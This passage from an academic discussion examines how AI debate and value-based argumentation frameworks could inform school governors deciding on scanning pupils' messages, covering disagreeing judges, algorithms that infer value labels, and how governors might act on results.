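Rahman and colleagues' results are discouraging for the use of AI models in place of human audiences. They gave GPT-4o personas based on their participants' backgrounds and beliefs. After a debate, the model's verdict matched the participant's in 66.1% of cases with a persona and 67.9% without one. With personas, the AI judges were more accurate than the human ones, at 78.5% against 70.1% when the debaters knew the persona. But greater accuracy about COVID-19 is no evidence that a model can reproduce an audience's judgement, which it must do to stand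 in for that audience.

### When the judges do not share a graph

Bench-Capon assumes that the parties agree on which arguments to consider and which attack which. This is optimistic for an AI debate, where each side gains if the record of arguments and attacks favours it. The governors may also disagree about that record. One of them might think that R does not answer Q at all, because any reading of private messages is an intrusion.

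*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) presents a framework in which people can disagree about how far something promotes or violates a value and about how much violation they would tolerate. Each person therefore has their own framework of arguments, and the group accepts only the arguments that belong to everyone's grounded extension.

Suppose a governor who puts privacy first leaves R's attack on Q out of their framework. Q then defeats P for this governor, so the group no longer accepts P. The report should record that the governors disagree about whether R answers Q, because persuading this governor that R is a good answer would restore the agreement. This approach may also miss agreement between governors who support the same plan but share no argument for it, such as when one accepts scanning only for the sake of safety and another only for the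 sake of learning.

Another option is to ask each judge directly which attacks succeed, and then look for labels that could explain the answers. Sadowski and Chudziak give a fast algorithm for this. They designed it for attacks whose success depends on circumstances, but it works equally well if we replace the circumstances with judges. It looks for a single assignment of values to arguments, together with a ranking for each judge, that reproduces every answer. Three requirements do most of the work:

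- An attack between arguments with the same value must succeed for every judge.
- If several arguments with one value attack arguments with another, a judge must let all of these attacks succeed or none.
- The preferences that a judge's answers imply must not form a circle.

If one governor says that R fails against Q, no shared labelling that gives both arguments the value "privacy" can explain the panel's answers. The organisers would then need to change a label or ask the governor what is wrong with R.

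Sometimes no assignment of values can explain a panel's answers. Sadowski and Chudziak generated random patterns of successful and failed attacks and found that few of them fitted any assignment. With three arguments, 54.9% fitted when there was one set of circumstances, and 1.5% when there were three. With five arguments and two sets of circumstances, only 0.003% fitted. People do not answer at random, so the answers of real panels should fit more often. But the figures suggest that a shared set of values will often fail to explain a panel's answers unless the judges actually reason that way.

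### What the governors can do with the result

Every audience can accept a claim that is false or a plan that is wrong. Every governor accepted scanning before anyone raised the problem of false alarms, and they would have continued to accept it if neither debater had noticed the problem. Debate offers some protection because the losing side has a reason to look for the missing objection. This works only if that side can find it, and two copies of the same model may overlook the same things. The report should therefore describe its results as provisional, and the governors should be able to add their own arguments.

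Another worry is that few conclusions will hold under every ranking, especially when a debate involves many values. If R has the label "cost", scanning fails the test because of the two rankings that put privacy first. But the governors need only ask themselves whether privacy comes first. If none of them thinks it does, they all accept the plan. In a larger debate, organisers could find out which values the participants most need to discuss by using a measure that Kampik and Nieves propose of how each value affects the level of agreement.

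When the governors disagree about the deciding preference, they could vote, although voting on values and voting on arguments can give different results. Who has the authority to decide depends on the law and the school's own rules, not on the procedure. Under the procedure, those who approve scanning after S has defeated R must say that they put safety above privacy. Parents can then dispute that preference, or ask why the same governors later rejected another safety measure because of privacy.

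The governors could also look for a plan that avoids the conflict, such as scanning only the accounts of pupils who agree to it. Q would no longer apply if the pupils' friends also had to agree. But someone might object that the pupils most at risk are the least likely to agree. This is an argument from safety, so it would defeat the new plan under every ranking. To compare the two plans, the governors would still have to ask how many pupils each is likely to help.
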